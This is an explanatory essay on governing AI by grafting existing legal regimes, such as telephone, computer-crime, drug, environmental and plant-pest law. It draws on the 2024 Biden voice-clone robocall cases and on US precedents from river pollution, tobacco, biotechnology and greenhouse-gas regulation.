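# Governing AI with existing law: what older legal regimes bring with them

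## The parts of a legal regime, and five questions for judging its fit

Much of the law that now applies to artificial intelligence is older than the technology. Product liability law developed to deal with defective goods, computer-crime law to deal with hacking, and export controls to deal with arms. A *legal regime* is a body of law with its own trigger, duties, standard of proof, enforcer, remedies and exemptions. *Grafting* means applying an existing regime to a new problem through new legislation, an agency's interpretation or a lawsuit. Grafting can put rules in force quickly, but it also brings in features that lawmakers designed for earlier problems, and some of these suit AI badly.

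Three legal proceedings over one set of phone calls in New Hampshire each ended differently. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, 9,581 automated calls went out to people on a list of likely Democratic voters. A voice much like President Biden's urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording with software from Eleven Labs, a voice-cloning company. Congress had passed no law on AI imitations of politicians, so those who took legal action against Kramer relied on older laws.

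The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks in the United States, fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. The calls violated the Act because they displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who had no part in them. A caller-ID violation does not depend on what the call contains, so the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) treats the cloned voice as evidence of bad intent. The commission charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls its staff had verified, then doubled the total because the conduct was grave.

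State prosecutors did worse when they charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary, which the national party had not sanctioned, was a straw poll that the suppression statute did not cover. They added that the recording never named Biden, who was not a declared candidate. The jury acquitted Kramer on every count (Holly Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*).

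The League of Women Voters and three voters who received the call sued under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 and two New Hampshire election statutes. In November 2025 a federal judge awarded each voter $7,500. The judge also issued an *injunction* (a court order to do or stop doing something) that bars Kramer from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Kramer said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC.

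### Taking a regime apart

The different endings come from differences in the parts of each law, and the 1991 Act is a convenient one to take to pieces.

The *trigger* is the fact that makes a law apply. Here it is a call to a home line that uses "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the consent of the person called. If Kramer had posted the same recording on a social network, the Act would not have applied. The 2009 Act has a different trigger, false caller information, so it would not have applied to Kramer if his calls had shown an accurate number, whatever the voice said.

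The next part of a regime is the person who bears the duty. The 1991 Act binds whoever initiates a call. Two calling companies dialled for Kramer, but the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) holds him liable on the ordinary principle that people answer for their agents. The plaintiffs also sued the calling companies and the phone carrier, but not Eleven Labs. Telephone law puts its duties on those who place and carry calls, and Eleven Labs, which made the voice software, does neither.

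The standard of conduct sets how well that person must behave. Under *negligence*, a defendant is liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. The 1991 Act is close to strict liability, because a call without consent breaches it and knowledge or wilfulness affects only the size of the award. The 2009 Act sets a much higher bar by requiring an intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

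The burden of proof matters as much as the standard. Criminal prosecutors had to convince the jury beyond reasonable doubt. The voters had to show only that their account was more likely true than not, a burden called preponderance of the evidence, so the court did not treat the acquittal as an obstacle.

An enforcer may be an agency, a prosecutor or an injured person, and who qualifies is sometimes in dispute. American courts disagree on whether private parties may sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act that the League relied on, and the New Hampshire court assumed that they may without deciding the question. Enforcers also have *enforcement habits*, which are settled ways of working, such as negotiating settlements or acting only on complaints. The FCC first proposed a $2 million penalty against Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls on the network, then settled for $1 million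 and a promise of stricter checks on customers.

Legislatures had set the damages amounts in the League's case years before. The 1991 Act gave each voter $500, and the two state statutes gave $1,000 apiece. The court tripled the $2,500 per voter because Kramer had acted knowingly. The injunction took more thought, and the magistrate judge recommended different wording from the plaintiffs' draft, noting that an order merely to obey a statute is usually too vague to enforce.

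The last part of a legal regime is its exemptions. The main one in the 1991 Act is consent, and the statute allows for others. A caller may lawfully use a cloned voice to phone anyone who has agreed to such calls.

### Three routes, and why lawmakers take them

Legislatures, agencies and plaintiffs can each extend an existing legal regime to AI, but they have different powers. A legislature can change any part of the regime it borrows, though doing so takes time. The European Union, for example, started from its existing product safety law when it drafted the AI Act.

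An agency can move faster, within the wording of its existing statute. On 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC (2024) ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the 1991 Act. The ruling took effect at once and gave state attorneys general a new basis for pursuing voice-cloning scams. Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that the commission had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November, which partly explains the speed. The ruling is less secure than it looks, because the US Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts hearing private suits under the same Act need not follow the FCC's reading of it.

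A plaintiff can sue without an official's permission if a statute allows the suit and the court recognises the injury. The League's case took 22 months from the calls to the judgment. The judgment seems a less important precedent than the League's supporters claim, because Kramer never appeared and the court therefore took the allegations against him as true. An earlier ruling in the same case carries more weight because the companies that distributed the calls contested the Voting Rights Act claim. In that ruling, the court held that a deceptive robocall could amount to attempted intimidation or coercion of voters.

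Reusing existing law is fast, and it brings settled case law, so nobody had to invent a theory for holding Kramer responsible for calls that others dialled. Existing staff may be the biggest advantage. A telephone-industry group that traces illegal calls had already identified Lingo by 6 February, when the FCC ordered the company to stop, and a task force of 51 state and other attorneys general was already working on robocalls. These advantages grow when a legislature is deadlocked, a pattern that Jody Freeman and David Spence studied across American agencies in *Old Statutes, New Problems* (2014).

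### Policy baggage

Risk regulation is a family of laws that try to measure and reduce dangers in advance, mostly while accepting that the dangerous thing will stay in use. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski argues that policymakers who choose it for AI also take on its "policy baggage", meaning the tools, tactics and troubles that have already appeared in other fields.

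She lists several problems. Risk regulation usually starts from the premise that engineers should repair a technology so that people can use it, which leaves little room for deciding not to use it. It works best on harms that someone can quantify. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, declined to consider terrorist attacks because, it said, nobody could quantify the risk. Officials can also present a policy choice as a technical finding. When American regulators had to turn animal studies of carcinogens into limits for human food, they settled on a factor of one hundred, based more on judgment than on science. Risk regulation also seldom compensates anyone, and it can remove compensation that people would otherwise have through *preemption*, in which federal law displaces conflicting state law. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that federal regulation of medical devices blocked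 patients' state-law claims. Without lawsuits, regulators also lose a steady source of information about what is going wrong.

How much of this baggage a law inherits depends on which older model its drafters copy. Kaminski distinguishes four. The first is the quantitative assessment, including cost-benefit analysis, that American agencies developed between the 1960s and 1980s. The second treats assessment as democratic oversight, as in the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an agency to publish the expected effects of a project before starting it. The third, the British model, directs inspectors towards the riskiest firms. The fourth, enterprise risk management, leaves a company to find and reduce its own risks, often with official guidance.

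The models can conflict even when they use the same term. An "impact assessment" may be a public document in an environmental statute, a file for the regulator in European data protection law, and an internal working paper in a company's risk process. Two people who agree that AI needs impact assessments may therefore want nearly opposite things. A company that must publish its assessment may look less hard for problems, but if it keeps the assessment private, outsiders cannot check it.

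Kaminski thinks the risk model may be a good enough fit for AI, and she does not conclude that regulation should drop it. Her examples also suggest that the baggage is not inevitable. American drug and nuclear regulators forbid a product until its maker has shown that it is safe, and she classes their work as risk regulation too. A legislature that notices the baggage can leave some of it out, but agencies and plaintiffs have less choice because they must work with the statute as written.

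### Does a new technology need its own law?

An older argument about the internet bears on whether and when to borrow from existing law. In "Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse" (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, pointed out that courts decide many cases about horse sales, kicks, races and veterinary care. He argued that a course collecting these cases would be shallow because the principles that decide them come from contract, tort and property law. He thought the same of cyberspace, and said lawmakers should get the general rules right and apply them. He doubted that they understood a fast-changing technology well enough to write special ones.

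Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in "The Law of the Horse" (1999) that law is only one of four things that constrain behaviour. The others are social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical or technical design of a place. A rule against selling pornography to children works tolerably in a shop, partly because the seller can usually see that a customer is a child. The same rule failed on the internet of the 1990s, where sellers could not see buyers, and a lawmaker who wanted the old result would have had to change the design of the network.

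Most of the disagreement is about whether a general rule depends on some background fact that the new technology removes. The robocall ruling supports Easterbrook's view. People dislike unwanted machine-made calls for reasons unrelated to how the machine produces the voice, so the 1991 wording still applied easily. Frontier AI removes more of the background facts that general rules depend on.

### What is unusual about frontier AI

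A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Generality is the first difficulty. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast such models with systems that developers train for one job, such as scoring loan applications. A single-purpose system has a defined task, known inputs and correct answers to test against, while a general-purpose model, which may draft both contracts and children's stories, has none of these. Wang and colleagues point to a New Mexico bill that would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output, which makes sense for a loan-scoring system but is puzzling for a chatbot. They argue that rules aimed at the model itself tend to fall back on technical measures such as its size or the computing power behind it, which are poor guides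 to harm, and they recommend regulating uses instead.

That advice leaves out the dangers of *internal use*, when a developer runs a model for testing, research or its own work before or without public release. If the model causes harm then, there may be no sale, customer or regulated use.

Another difficulty is that AI models can be copied. *Model weights* are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Unlike a manufacturer that recalls a defective car, a developer cannot recall weights that strangers have downloaded or stolen, so controls applied after release may come too late.

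Many laws depend on what a person knew or intended. One is computer-crime law, the regime at issue in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions on computers with little or no step-by-step human approval, so it may do something the law forbids without any human having chosen that step.

The last difficulty is the size of the possible harm. Noam Kolt, in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), argues that AI developers underinvest in safety because they compete hard on performance and are unlikely to bear the social cost of what their systems do. Bankruptcy makes this worse, because a firm cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm can expect to pay at most $10 million,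 one hundredth of that, even if every victim sues and wins. Kolt counts general-purpose systems among the gaps in existing proposals, because a failure in one model can spread through everything built on it. Wang and colleagues also start from generality, but they call the model a poor target, while Kolt gives a reason to attend to it. Both can be right about different harms. A discriminatory hiring tool is best handled where the hiring happens, but theft of a model's weights can be prevented only where they are stored.

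### Five questions

These features suggest five questions to put to any regime that someone proposes to graft onto frontier AI.

1. Does the trigger reach frontier models, including internal use? Sales, exports and advertisements are common triggers, and a developer may run a dangerous model for months without any of them.
2. Does the duty fall on whoever can prevent the harm? That may be the developer, a business that builds on the model, the user or the company that hosts the weights. A duty on the wrong one produces lawsuits and little prevention.
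3. Can the enforcer find out and judge what happened? Phone companies keep call records and investigators know how to read them. The records of what an AI model did may sit entirely with its developer, and an agency may lack anyone who can interpret them.
4. Does the remedy arrive in time and at the right size? An award of $7,500 after 22 months may be adequate for an unlawful phone call. It would be useless against copied weights.
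5. What unwanted incentives or exemptions come too? If a law punishes firms for dangers they knew about, a firm may prefer not to look. An exemption for research, harmless elsewhere, could cover the riskiest work in AI.

Doing well on four of these questions does not make up for failing the other. For example, even the best-designed remedy is useless if the trigger never operates.

A dispute over wind illustrates the questions. Oil reservoirs run beneath many properties, and American courts long ago adopted the "rule of capture" from the law of wild animals. Under this rule, a landowner owns whatever comes up the well, even if it drained from under a neighbour's field. In 1907 Pennsylvania's highest court said the neighbour could "go and do likewise". Wind also crosses boundaries, and a turbine slows the air behind it, so a landowner who builds near the property line can spoil the site next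 door. Vanessa Casado Pérez and Yael Lifshitz, whose work on legal borrowing Kaminski draws on, have warned of problems with modelling wind rights on oil and gas. Suppose a court modelled them that way anyway.

The trigger would easily cover turbines, since a turbine owner, like an oil well owner, takes something that flows across a boundary. A court could also establish the facts, probably better than with oil, because anyone can measure wind speed on both sides of a fence. The duty fits badly, because only the upwind owner can prevent the loss by moving the turbine, and the rule of capture puts no duty on that owner. The remedy fails too, because a neighbour who drills a second well recovers some of the oil, but one who builds a second turbine downwind gets only the slower air. As for incentives, the oil rule set off races to drill along property lines, and a wind version would reward whoever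 built first on the upwind edge. Oil-producing states eventually required minimum distances between wells, but a court that borrowed only the rule of capture would not bring that requirement with it.

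## How old statutes met river pollution, tobacco, biotechnology and greenhouse gases

The wind dispute is hypothetical, but American agencies, prosecutors and courts have often stretched real statutes in the same way. Since the 1960s they have applied a navigation law to river pollution, a drug law to cigarettes, a plant-pest law to engineered crops and an air pollution law to greenhouse gases. Congress later passed laws specifically for river pollution and tobacco, but it has passed no comprehensive law for engineered crops or greenhouse gases.

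Wallach (2013), in *When Can You Teach an Old Law New Tricks?*, points out that people who think the government is neglecting a problem can blame weak enforcement, a mistaken interpretation or a gap in the legislation. Blaming the interpretation avoids a vote in Congress but leads to what Wallach calls statutory mismatch. Lawmakers chose the old words with other facts in mind, so they may cover too much, too little or the wrong thing.

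### River pollution

Congress passed the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 to keep waterways open to boats. Section 10 prohibited obstructions. Section 13, known as the Refuse Act, made it a crime to put "any refuse matter" into navigable water without a permit, which the Army Corps of Engineers could grant for discharges that would not harm anchorage or navigation. The law professor Michael Herz writes in the online journal Jotwell that these provisions worked as anyone would expect for about two-thirds of a century.

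The Supreme Court then loosened the link to navigation. In *United States v. Republic Steel* (1960), particles of mill waste had settled on the bed of the Calumet River and made the river shallower, which the Court counted as an obstruction. In *United States v. Standard Oil* (1966), a company had accidentally let aviation gasoline run into a river in Florida. The Court held that the gasoline was refuse, although it did not block boats and the company could have sold it.

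This made cases unusually easy for prosecutors to bring. They had to show that a factory had put something in the water without a permit, but not that it had hurt anyone. Prosecutors worried about pollution took up the new reading in the 1960s, and the Justice and Interior Departments followed under President Nixon.

The rest of the Act was poorly suited to controlling pollution. The maximum fine was $2,500, a trivial sum for a steel mill. An exemption for liquid flowing from streets and sewers left cities free to discharge sewage. The Act also set no limit on how much waste was too much, because its drafters had cared only about navigation. In December 1970 Nixon tried to fill these gaps with an executive order creating a permit programme for industrial discharges. He remarked that the Act's potential for pollution control "has only recently been recognized". A year later a federal court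 in Washington halted the programme in *Kalur v. Resor*, partly because the Corps had not prepared the environmental impact statements that another recent law required.

The programme never quite took hold, as Herz puts it, but Congress built on it. The Clean Water Act of 1972 replaced it with a permit system run mainly by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), with limits based on available technology and water quality. City sewage works now needed permits too. Congress converted companies' pending Refuse Act applications into applications under the new law, so they did not have to start again. Nixon vetoed the bill over its cost, and members of both parties voted to override him. Wallach argues that the old Act had an important influence on the design of the new one because it had changed the situation Congress faced when it legislated.

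In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation* (1973), the Supreme Court agreed that the 1899 Act covered pollution that did not obstruct navigation. But it also ruled that the company could defend itself by showing that the Corps' regulations, which had long tied the Act to navigation, had misled it. When an enforcer gives an old criminal law a new meaning, the first defendants may therefore escape liability because they relied on the old one.

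### Tobacco

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that nicotine was a drug and cigarettes were devices for delivering it. It relied on the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which covers products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". For decades the FDA had said that it had no power over cigarettes unless the seller made health claims for them. It changed its mind after obtaining evidence, much of it from the companies' internal documents, that manufacturers knew about nicotine's effects and designed their products to produce them.

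The FDA regulated tobacco using its powers over devices, which were more flexible than its powers over drugs. Its rule barred sales to anyone under 18, restricted vending machines and limited advertising that children would see. The agency did not propose to ban cigarettes. It reasoned that tens of millions of Americans were addicted, and that a sudden ban would drive many of them to a black market.

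That restraint led the Supreme Court to strike down the rule in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), holding by five votes to four that the FDA had no authority over tobacco as people ordinarily sell it. Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, noted that the 1938 Act requires the FDA to keep a device off the market unless there is reasonable assurance that it is safe. The FDA had itself found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, so if the Act applied, the agency would have to ban cigarettes. But a ban would contradict the six tobacco statutes Congress had passed since 1965, all of which assumed that people could go on buying tobacco. The majority therefore concluded that Congress had not meant the Act to cover cigarettes.

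Justice Breyer, in dissent, disputed that finding cigarettes unsafe obliged the FDA to ban them. In his view the Act let the agency choose among remedies and compare dangers, so it could decide that leaving cigarettes on sale under restrictions would kill fewer people than prohibition. The dispute was about the remedy. Almost nobody denied that nicotine affects the body and that the companies knew it, so tobacco fitted the Act's test for coverage well. The 1938 Act failed because it was designed to separate safe medical products from unsafe ones and had no obvious place for a product that is deadly, legal and widely used.

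O'Connor also argued more generally that Congress would not have delegated a decision of such "economic and political significance" in so cryptic a way. Later courts built a doctrine on that argument.

Nine years after the decision, Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which gives the FDA power over "tobacco products" as a separate category. The Act replaces the test of safety and effectiveness, which no cigarette could pass, with a test of whether a measure is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". It also forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes outright or reduce their nicotine to zero, which settles the question that had divided the Court. Congress ordered the agency to reissue, with limited changes, the 1996 rule that had lost in court, and the FDA did so in 2010.

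### Biotechnology

In 1986 the Reagan administration chose to regulate biotechnology as a whole under existing statutes, with some new regulations. Its Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology rested on the view that genetic engineering created no special kind of danger. The EPA would handle engineered pesticides, the FDA would handle food and drugs, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) would handle crops.

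The USDA had no statute on engineered crops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), it used, and still uses, its authority to prevent the introduction and spread of plant pests, which are insects, fungi, bacteria, viruses and other organisms that injure plants. In 1987 its inspection service, now the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), began regulating an engineered plant under that authority if the developer had used genetic material from a listed plant pest, or if APHIS had other reason to suspect that the plant was a pest.

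The connection worked because the standard way to put a new gene into a plant was to let *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, carry it in. Since *Agrobacterium* is a plant pest, nearly every engineered crop of the period met the test. The test had little to do with what the new gene did, so a developer who made the same plant by shooting DNA into its cells on tiny metal particles, with no pest sequences, could fall outside the rules.

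Developers noticed that plants made without plant-pest material could fall outside USDA regulation. In 2011 the department told Scotts, a lawn-care company, that a herbicide-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass made this way was not subject to regulation. Gene editing widened the gap because it can change a plant's own DNA without leaving foreign material behind. In 2016 the department gave the same answer about a mushroom that a Pennsylvania State University scientist had edited with the tool CRISPR to make it brown more slowly. A grass that spreads its pollen on the wind is very different from a mushroom missing a few DNA bases, but neither met the trigger for regulation.

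The same mismatch limited what APHIS could do about plants it did regulate. Farmers and environmental groups objected to an alfalfa engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate, because it could cross with conventional alfalfa and encourage heavier spraying. In 2013 a federal appeals court held that these harms did not make the alfalfa a plant pest. Once APHIS had concluded that the crop was not a pest, it could no longer impose conditions on it.

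Engineered animals went to the FDA, which had to find its own legal basis for regulating them. It chose the 1938 definition of a drug, which it had also tried to apply to cigarettes. Since 2009 the agency has held that altered DNA in an animal affects the structure or function of the animal's body and so requires approval as a new animal drug. It approved a fast-growing salmon in 2015, about twenty years after the developer began the process. It had earlier let a fluorescent aquarium fish go on sale without approval, on the ground that nobody would eat it. A gene-edited mushroom could thus reach the market on the basis of a letter, while an engineered fish might need a drug application or nothing at all, depending on whether it was food.

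APHIS tried to fix its part of the system with a May 2020 rule. The rule exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could also produce, and for other plants it focused more on the new trait than on the method used to produce it. The American Society of Plant Biologists' *Policy Update* reports that the rule followed more than fifteen years of proposals and consultation, and that more than 200 crops went through its process in the next four years.

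On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down because of flaws in how APHIS had made it, as Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms* explains. The agency had to drop the rule's exemptions. Decisions it had already made stayed valid, but for everything else it went back to the plant-pest trigger. APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* gives the dates on which each of the older procedures restarted, from 8 January to 3 March 2025.

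Under the restored system, APHIS still decides on products one at a time. On 28 August 2026, it announced that it was deregulating an American chestnut engineered to tolerate the fungus that nearly wiped out the species (Bergeson, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*, 2026). The agency had first asked for public comment on the tree in 2020. Its statute required it to decide whether the chestnut was a plant pest. The statute does not assign anyone the harder question of whether people should release an engineered tree to spread through wild forests for centuries.

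### Greenhouse gases

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for new vehicles if their emissions cause or contribute to air pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. When the EPA declined to apply this to greenhouse gases, Massachusetts and others sued. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court held, five to four, that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. It also held that the EPA could not use policy reasons that the Act did not mention to avoid deciding whether the gases were dangerous.

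This result is hard to square with the tobacco decision, since in both cases the general words of an old statute covered a vast problem that Congress had not considered when it wrote them. Wallach reconciles the two decisions by arguing that judges assess how well Congress is working on the subject. They reject a novel reading that would displace a functioning legislature, and accept one as second best when they think Congress is stuck. Congress had legislated repeatedly on tobacco but had done little on climate. The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The four dissenters in the tobacco case were all in the majority in 2007, and only Justice Kennedy switched sides. Judges may also be poor at predicting what Congress will do. Congress took nine years to act on tobacco, and in 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill for greenhouse gases that died in the Senate.

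In December 2009 the EPA issued an endangerment finding, the formal judgment that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare, which obliged it to regulate them. Emission standards for cars followed in May 2010. As Freeman and Spence (2014) explain in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, once the EPA had regulated greenhouse gases from cars, it considered them a regulated pollutant under the whole Clean Air Act, and this triggered two permit programmes for buildings and factories. One requires a permit to build or substantially modify a major source of pollution, and the other requires a permit to operate one. A source is major if it has the potential to emit 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the programme and the type of source.

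Those numbers could not work for carbon dioxide because they would cover apartment blocks, whereas for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides they picked out large industrial plants. Potential emissions are what equipment would release if it ran all year. A natural-gas burner releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide for every million British thermal units (Btu) of fuel. One hundred tons a year is 200,000 pounds, or about 23 pounds an hour, which a burner of roughly 195,000 Btu an hour will produce. That is the capacity of two large home furnaces. The same burner releases only about a tenth of a pound of nitrogen oxides, one of the pollutants that Congress had in mind, per million Btu, so it would have to be more than a thousand times bigger to reach 100 tons.

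The EPA's own estimates, which the Supreme Court later quoted, give the scale of the problem.

| | Before | With greenhouse gases at the statutory thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for construction permits, per year | about 800 | nearly 82,000 |
| Cost to permitting agencies, per year | $12 million | more than $1.5 billion |
| Sources that need operating permits | fewer than 15,000 | about 6.1 million |
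| Cost to permitting agencies, per year | $62 million | $21 billion |

Applying the Clean Air Act's thresholds to greenhouse gases would have multiplied construction permits about a hundredfold and operating permits about four hundredfold. In 2010 the EPA responded with the Tailoring Rule, which raised the threshold for new sources of greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons, 400 times the higher statutory figure and 1,000 times the lower one. This limited the programmes to roughly the kind of plant that Congress had meant them to cover. But the EPA had done this by replacing numbers that Congress had written into the Act.

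Freeman and Spence argue from this episode that agencies with outdated statutes act strategically rather than simply seeking power. These agencies weigh what the president and Congress want and how likely a court is to overrule them, and sometimes they shrink their own jurisdiction. The EPA negotiated the car standards so carefully that the whole industry promised not to sue if the final version matched the proposal. In the Tailoring Rule, it gave up authority over millions of small sources that the statute seemed to cover. Freeman and Spence find similar caution in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which had to adapt a 1935 statute to modern electricity markets. The commission had more room to adapt because its duty was to keep rates "just and reasonable", a more flexible standard than "250 tons". Congress also amended the commission's powers from time to time, but left the EPA's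 unchanged for over twenty years.

The Supreme Court rejected the EPA's cautious Tailoring Rule in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), holding that an agency may not rewrite clear numerical thresholds to make its own reading of a statute workable. The Court thought the need to rewrite them suggested that the reading was wrong. Greenhouse gases alone could no longer make a source "major", but the EPA could still limit greenhouse gas emissions from sources that needed a construction permit anyway because of other pollutants. This reduced the EPA's reach only slightly, because those sources produced 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, against 86% for the sources its preferred approach would have covered.

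The Clean Power Plan of 2015 sought to cut carbon dioxide from power plants. It relied on a provision that lets the EPA set limits for existing plants according to the "best system of emission reduction". Earlier rules had generally treated a system as a measure an operator could take at the plant, such as fitting a scrubber. The plan also counted shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar across the grid. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 before it took effect, and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it ruled six to three that Congress had not clearly given the agency that power. A 2024 rule kept to technology at the plant and relied on capturing and storing carbon.

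EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), a rule published in February, withdraws the 2009 finding and repeals every greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. The agency now reads the Act as covering pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It adds that removing all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature by less than the margin of error of the measurements. In 2009 it had put those vehicles' share of global emissions at 4.3% and reasoned that every contributor to a global problem must do its part. The argument over what "contribute" means is an example of statutory mismatch, because Congress chose the word for smog, where a country's own cars can be a large part of the problem. If a source counts only when regulating it would measurably change the global climate, almost no single kind of source will count.

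Massachusetts, 24 other states and territories and many private groups have challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 5 October 2026 the court refused to suspend the rule while the case proceeds and asked the parties for a briefing plan, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. The February rule did not change limits on stationary sources, as Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* points out. The agency turned to those in September, when it repealed most of the 2024 standards for power plants and proposed to repeal the rest, according to an EPA fact sheet (2026). Some power-plant standards therefore remain until the agency completes the second repeal, although Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* already treats regulation of that sector as over.

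Freeman and Spence had expected agency policies that survived in court to last, because industry would adapt to them and they would become hard to reverse. The endangerment finding survived in court and lasted sixteen years, until a change of administration led the agency that had issued it to withdraw it.

### The major questions doctrine and Loper Bright

Two lines of Supreme Court decisions now make such reinterpretation much harder than it was in 2009. For forty years, under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts had to accept the responsible agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, even if it was not the best one. An agency could also change its reading, since an ambiguous statute might have several reasonable ones.

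*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that deference. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, looking for its single best reading at the time it was enacted. They may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has held it ever since. Congress can also give an agency discretion by letting it define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate", as the 2009 tobacco law does. The court then checks only that the agency has stayed within the bounds of that discretion.

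Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency that asserts authority of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, and a merely plausible reading of the statute is not enough. The Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* and traced it back to earlier cases, including the tobacco case. The Court was suspicious in *West Virginia* because the EPA had found a sweeping new power in an old and rarely used provision, and because Congress had considered similar programmes and declined to pass them. The majority treated a statute's breadth as a reason for doubt when the question was large enough. Justice Kagan, in dissent, thought that Congress had used broad words precisely so that the agency could deal with problems nobody had yet foreseen.

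If a federal agency announced that a decades-old statute on business practices allowed it to license every frontier model before release, courts would give its reading little or none of the respect that *Loper Bright* leaves available. The reading would neither date from the statute's enactment nor be long-standing. The case would also closely fit the major questions doctrine, given the size of the industry and the age of the statute. Any AI licensing bill that Congress had considered but not passed would count as evidence against the agency, and the companies could afford to sue. Wallach observes that most adaptations of old laws upset nobody, and that fights start when a new reading creates distinct losers. Few businesses wanted to defend cloned voices in unsolicited calls, which helps explain why the FCC's 2024 ruling met so little resistance.

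Smaller moves have better prospects. The FCC's ruling depended on the meaning of a single word and claimed no new power over the companies that build voice software. An agency could also copy the fallback that the EPA kept in 2014 and attach AI conditions to firms that it already regulates for other reasons, such as banks, airlines or the makers of medical devices. That would reach many uses of AI, but it would miss a developer that runs a model internally and is in no regulated trade. An emergency could change these prospects, because courts tend to accept strained readings more readily when waiting for Congress looks dangerous, as Wallach also notes.

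If agencies are as strategic as Freeman and Spence describe, though, the most common effect of these doctrines will be to deter agencies from issuing rules they expect courts to strike down, and those unissued rules will not appear in court decisions.

*Loper Bright* also makes an agency's retreat harder to reverse. Under *Chevron*, a later administration could have returned to the 2009 reading of the Clean Air Act by arguing that it was reasonable. If the courts now agree with the EPA that the best reading excludes climate change, only Congress can change that. An agency that defends a weak legal theory about AI in court could therefore lose its rule and also prevent later administrations from using the same theory. Both doctrines restrict only federal agencies, however. Congress and the state legislatures can still write new law, and a private plaintiff who sues under an old statute needs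 only to persuade a judge.

### Bridges and dead ends

In the two successful cases, the borrowed law hurt people who had the influence to get it replaced. After 1966 a factory that discharged anything without a permit was committing a crime, and for a time there was no working system for granting permits. Industry had its own reasons to want a law that specified how much it could discharge. The plant-pest rule put no such pressure on anyone. A company that disliked it could often avoid it by changing its laboratory method, and critics who wanted stricter control had no leverage. The Tailoring Rule may have had a similar effect, because it spared six million small sources whose owners were the people most likely to demand that Congress fix the Act. It is hard to believe, though, that any agency could have gone through with regulating them.

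Pressure also works only if the legislature can respond, and this probably matters more than anything an agency does. Congress replaced the Refuse Act programme within two years, at a time when it was regularly passing environmental laws, and it would quite likely have legislated on water without the old statute. On climate it deadlocked in 2009 and 2010 despite a Supreme Court decision, agency action and a bill that had passed one chamber. Four cases are too few to separate these causes, but they suggest that applying an old law to a new problem speeds up a legislature that is already acting and does much less when the legislature is deadlocked.

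A borrowed law also has to leave something that the next law can use. The Refuse Act left permit applications. When the FDA lost in the Supreme Court, it still had a finished rule, a public record of what tobacco companies had known, and a clear account from the Court of what a new statute would need to change, so the loss did not end the effort to regulate tobacco. The plant-pest system has produced decades of decisions about whether particular plants are pests, which would help very little with a statute on the ecological effects of engineered organisms. An agency or plaintiff choosing among weak old laws to govern AI would do well to prefer one that forces developers to disclose how their models behave, even if its penalties are small.

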